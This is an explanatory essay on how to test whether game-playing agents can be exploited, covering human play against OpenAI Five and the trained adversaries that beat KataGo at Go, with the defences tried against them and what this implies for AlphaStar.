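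The gap between the testers' 25% win rate and the Arena's 0.6% does not show that the Capture the Flag agents were more exploitable than OpenAI Five, because the Arena's figure is an average over thousands of mostly unpractised teams. The right comparison is with the Arena's best team, which won far more than 25% of its games. The testers' figure is also imprecise if it came from few games. Their win and draw rates fit four wins and one draw in 16 games, though they would also fit larger numbers of games. With 16 games, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

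Judging whether the testers adapted also requires knowing how often they won at the start. If they lost every game in the first hour and won a quarter in the last, they were learning, and another 12 hours might have put them ahead. If they won a quarter from the beginning, they had learned nothing useful from practice.

### Designing a test of adaptation

A test of how well people learn to beat an agent has to keep both the agent and the game the same throughout. OpenAI updated its bot between matches in 2017, but kept the agent unchanged in the Arena. The developers said that updates to Dota 2 were the main obstacle to leaving OpenAI Five open to the public, because it would fall further behind with each new version. They thought it possible to keep a copy of the old version running, but this would have been harder for ordinary players to use.

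Opponents also need to know that they are playing the agent, and which version, so they can apply what they learned in earlier games. Blind ladder play prevents this by design. Giving opponents the agent's replays would help them learn faster.

They then need many attempts, and the researchers need to report the results by attempt number. Pooled results cannot show learning, but results by attempt can also mislead if players are free to stop when they like. Suppose 50 strong teams each have a 10% chance of beating the agent and 50 weak teams have a 1% chance, and nobody improves. The weak teams give up after two games, while the strong ones play ten:

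| Attempt | Teams still playing | Share of games won by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100 | 5.5% |
| 3–10 | 50 | 10% |

The win rate almost doubles, even though no team learned anything. Researchers can avoid this by having every team agree to a fixed number of games, or by comparing each team's later games with its earlier ones.

In an open event, people also learn from one another. Arena players collected the agent's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, so a team playing its first game on Sunday could use what others had discovered on Friday. This effect was small or slow. WIN.gg reports that three teams had won after the first 1,000 games, and the paper's total of 29 means that 26 more won in the remaining 6,257. The rate rose from 3 to about 4 new winning teams per 1,000 games, which could easily be chance. Researchers could separate learning from others from learning through repeated play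 by asking some teams to keep their findings to themselves.

A useful test could be smaller than the Arena. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the human win rate from 10% to 30%, it would need about 60 games at the start and 60 at the end, and somewhat more if games by the same team tend to have similar results. Twelve teams could provide these with their first and last five games out of 30. At 45 minutes per game, each team would play for about 23 hours, less than the nearly 30 hours that one Arena player put in over four days. Running the agent would be cheap, since the developers said that 32 processor cores were enough for a game. Most of the cost would be the players' time. Paying them for each win, as Sokota and colleagues paid Niemeijer, would give them a reason to keep looking for a better plan after losing the first ten games.

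## Adversaries trained after release: the case of Go

A program can play a frozen agent a million times and learn from every game, while a team of people has time for only a few dozen games. DeepMind and OpenAI never released AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, so outsiders could not train a program against either. The closest public evidence comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022).

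In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. When the opponent fills the last empty crossing that a group touches, the whole group is removed. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see the whole board, so Go is a game of perfect information, unlike StarCraft II and Dota 2.

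KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, learned by self-play. Its neural network takes a position and estimates the probability of each possible move and who will win. Before moving, the program also searches likely continuations and evaluates the resulting positions. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the version they attacked plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits it plays better than any person.

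### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo, the victim, and trained a second network, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

In ordinary self-play, a program learns from both sides' moves and predicts its opponent's moves by assuming the opponent plays as it does. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but did not simulate KataGo's own search, which would have taken too much computation.

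The adversary started from random parameters, so at first it lost nearly every game. KataGo's developers publish its whole training history, which let the researchers start training against an early, weak version. Once the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. After it reached the newest version, the researchers gradually increased that version's search, up to 131,072 visits. AlphaStar's main exploiters had a similar curriculum, but their targets kept learning.

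The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are hopelessly placed and remove them before counting. The computer rules KataGo used count every stone left on the board. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the areas KataGo dominated. When both players passed, those stray stones prevented KataGo from scoring the areas. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. One move before losing by 86 points, its network predicted an average win of about 134.

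Wang and colleagues had switched off the settings that make KataGo pass out of human-like politeness, though some people suspected these had caused the passes. A better objection is that the trick worked only against KataGo with little or no search. The researchers then added a rule that let KataGo pass only when this could not change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a new one.

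### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The second adversary won by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that looped around and joined up with itself:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo is strong. The stones look lost.
2. KataGo surrounds them, and its surrounding stones connect into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. Once the ring can no longer escape, the adversary fills its remaining empty crossings and captures all of it.

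In one game the researchers analysed, the adversary began the inner group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at about move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189. Wang and colleagues think a person who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

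They also tested whether the ring shape itself caused the mistake by changing the colour of one or two stones in positions containing a ring. This broke the ring but did not change who was ahead or which next moves were best. The evaluations of many KataGo versions changed greatly, which is good evidence that the network misjudges rings in particular, and not just complicated positions.

More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

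| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the true win rate in the last row could be from about 58% to 84%. Searching 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so search is not a practical defence. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion visits.

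Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against the protected KataGo at 4,096 visits. *Approximate exploitability* had reported a similar attack on a copy of AlphaZero, which lost 65% of its games with 800 visits. But Wang and colleagues estimate that the AlphaZero copy might have ranked only among the top 300 human players, so it could have lost for lack of skill, whereas KataGo at 4,096 visits was far stronger than any person.

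### A champion-beater that loses to novices

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Wang and colleagues also ran it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at a disadvantage in these games because it predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since it also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

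The adversary, KataGo and the novice form a cycle. Suppose the adversary beats KataGo in 97% of games, KataGo always beats the novice, and the novice always beats the adversary. If all three play one another equally often, they will have almost equal ratings. Adding the adversary cuts KataGo's share of the Nash mixture from 100% to 34% and raises the novice's from 0% to 32%.

Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that cycles become rare among strong players, and Wang and colleagues present their result as a counterexample. The two papers conflict only partly, because Czarnecki and colleagues had also proved that games like Go contain strange strategies of the kind Wang and colleagues found. They did not expect people to use such strategies, but people learned to use this one.

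### Other programs, and a person

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs that play better than people. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary also predicted their moves with KataGo's network, so its predictions were often wrong.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot run by other people that was the strongest bot on KGS at the time. He also won after giving it 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones, which are placed on the board before the game to help the weaker player. A professional given nine stones would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits.

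Other players have used the method against several more programs. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among those it has beaten. Pelrine had far fewer games to learn from than the adversary, so he must have learned a general plan rather than memorised a sequence of moves.

### Why nobody had noticed

KataGo had been public for about three years, and players used it as a practice partner and to analyse their own games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used either weakness against it before. Wu suggested that networks like KataGo's have trouble judging rings, but that rings are normally very rare. Each of the usual tests could miss a weakness like this for its own reasons:

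- Ratings and cross-play between checkpoints use opponents from the same training run. If both sides wrongly consider a ring safe, neither will try to capture it, and a newer version can keep beating the older ones.
- Matches between programs have a similar limit. KataGo beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but both of them also misjudged rings.
- Professionals play moves they think are good. ELF OpenGo won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 players, which by Wang and colleagues' calculation rules out a true win rate below about 83%. But people have since beaten ELF OpenGo with the ring method.
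- Public play is less restrictive, but the attack looks like a defeat until near the end. In the sample game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. An experimenting player would have had to keep going for more than 150 further moves with no sign of success.

Using KataGo for analysis may have made the weakness harder to find, because the analysis gives players no independent check on positions that KataGo misjudges.

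A weaker version of KataGo sometimes resisted the adversary better than the newest version did. The adversary's win rate against one early version fell as the adversary learned to beat later ones. That early version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the threatened group. This would look like forgetting in a cross-play matrix, but only if the matrix included the adversary.

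### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This training worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits. The retrained adversary still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

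Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and two others. By then, KataGo's developers were starting a few tenths of a percent of its training games from such positions. A new adversary won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, at 512 visits, after training with 6% of the computation used to train that network.

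This adversary, which did not use rings, led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back but couldn't, because Go forbids repeating an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. Tseng and colleagues call this the gift attack. Its win rate fell as KataGo searched more, but the ring attack still worked at higher visit counts.

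Next, they tried nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With at least moderate search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to earlier adversaries, but new adversaries could still beat it.

KataGo and the other programs all used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining small local patterns. Wu had suggested that this might be why they misjudged large rings, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals, but the ring attack beat it too.

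| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, after further training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, same adversary as above | 4,096 | 4% |
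| Transformer program | Ring, after further training | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows show that every program remained beatable. They can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries trained for different amounts of time and the programs used different amounts of search. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, adds that attacks on defended versions took more training computation than attacks on the undefended KataGo.

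Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays an identical opponent has little incentive to explore. The transformer result supports this only by elimination. A much deeper network might still learn to judge rings, and networks trained by another method might have the same fault.

### Go programs in 2026

The May 2024 network is the newest KataGo network for which a trained attack's results appear to be public. KataGo's networks have kept training since then, and the May 2026 release, described in *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), added experimental support for training transformers. The release notes from April 2025 to May 2026 list no changes related to rings, but they cover the program and not the training of the networks, which could have improved without being mentioned. It is therefore unknown whether current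 versions would resist a new attack. One would probably work, although it might require more computation, because each defended version up to 2024 was beaten by an adversary trained with a fraction of the computation used to train that version.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an opponent network. Because this takes less computation, it could make it practical to look for weaknesses in more systems. However, a bad decision in a chosen situation is weaker evidence than a lost game, because an opponent may not be able to bring that situation about.

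A match in July 2026 gives a recent measure of KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it three times, starting each game with two handicap stones, worth about 18 points. He chose the handicap because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as he said in Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He lost the first game and won the next two, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

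Shin had studied KataGo for months. Reports of the match describe him trying to avoid fights and protect his lead, and don't mention rings. He said afterwards that he still couldn't be sure of beating it consistently with two stones. Three games are too few to tell whether he could, but the contrast with Pelrine is too large to be luck. Shin, the world's best player, needed a two-stone advantage against the 2026 version, while Pelrine had beaten an earlier version after giving it nine stones.

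### Would the same attack have beaten AlphaStar or OpenAI Five?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five never faced a comparable attack in public, so the Go results are only indirect evidence about them. KataGo was much further ahead of people than either agent was and still lost to adversaries, which is the strongest reason to expect similar weaknesses in them. Both agents also chose their actions directly from their networks, whereas KataGo searches ahead. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games to the second adversary.

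StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide information from players, which creates another source of weakness that Go lacks. In a perfect-information game, a perfect player could reveal its whole strategy and be no worse off. When moves are hidden, a predictable agent can lose even if each of its choices is sensible, because its opponent can prepare a counter. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could have had both kinds of weakness.

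There are also reasons an attack might be harder in these games. A Go player can give up most of the board and win it all back with one capture. A StarCraft player who falls behind in resources has a smaller army in every later fight, so an elaborate trap that requires losing ground first puts the attacker at a greater disadvantage. The attacker also can't see everything the agent is doing. Simple plans can still work, and the Arena team that beat OpenAI Five ten times by split-pushing did so without a training algorithm.

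Like KataGo, OpenAI Five trained without exploiters. Its games against older checkpoints would have helped only if one of those checkpoints had learned to exploit the weakness. AlphaStar is harder to judge because its league did include exploiters. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a league may be more robust than self-play, and Tseng and colleagues call population methods promising, but neither team tested one on Go.

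Exploiters would plausibly have found some weakness in KataGo, given the amount of computation needed. One attempt by an AlphaStar main exploiter could last for about 2% of a main agent's training steps. Tseng and colleagues report that the second adversary first beat KataGo playing without search after 164 GPU days of training, or about 1% of the computation used to train KataGo. But that early version did not use rings, so exploiters trained with a similar amount of computation might have found a different weakness and missed the ring.

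Finding the ring attack would also not have been enough to fix the weakness. The nine rounds of attack and defence are the closest published equivalent in Go to training against exploiters, and the resulting program beat each known adversary but remained vulnerable to slightly different rings. The comparison is imperfect because each of those adversaries continued from the previous one, while AlphaStar's main exploiters returned to the imitation network after every attempt. A league with several exploiters might have covered more variations, but AlphaStar's exploiters also had to stay close to human play, and the ring attack begins with moves that no good player would make.

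The most direct evidence against relying on exploiters comes from outside Go, in *FightLadder*, where a league-trained agent still lost nearly every game to a new exploiter, although its league was far smaller than DeepMind's. The Go attack therefore makes it likely that AlphaStar had weaknesses its league had missed, but it is little help in estimating how much computation an attacker would have needed to find them.

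Researchers could test the value of exploiters by training two Go programs with equal computation, one by plain self-play and one in an AlphaStar-style league, then freezing both and attacking each with the same training budget. A 13×13 board would need less computation than the full one, and the second adversary could already build and capture rings on boards of 12×12 and larger. If the league-trained program took ten times as much computation to beat as the self-play one, this would be good evidence that AlphaStar's exploiters had given AlphaStar some protection.
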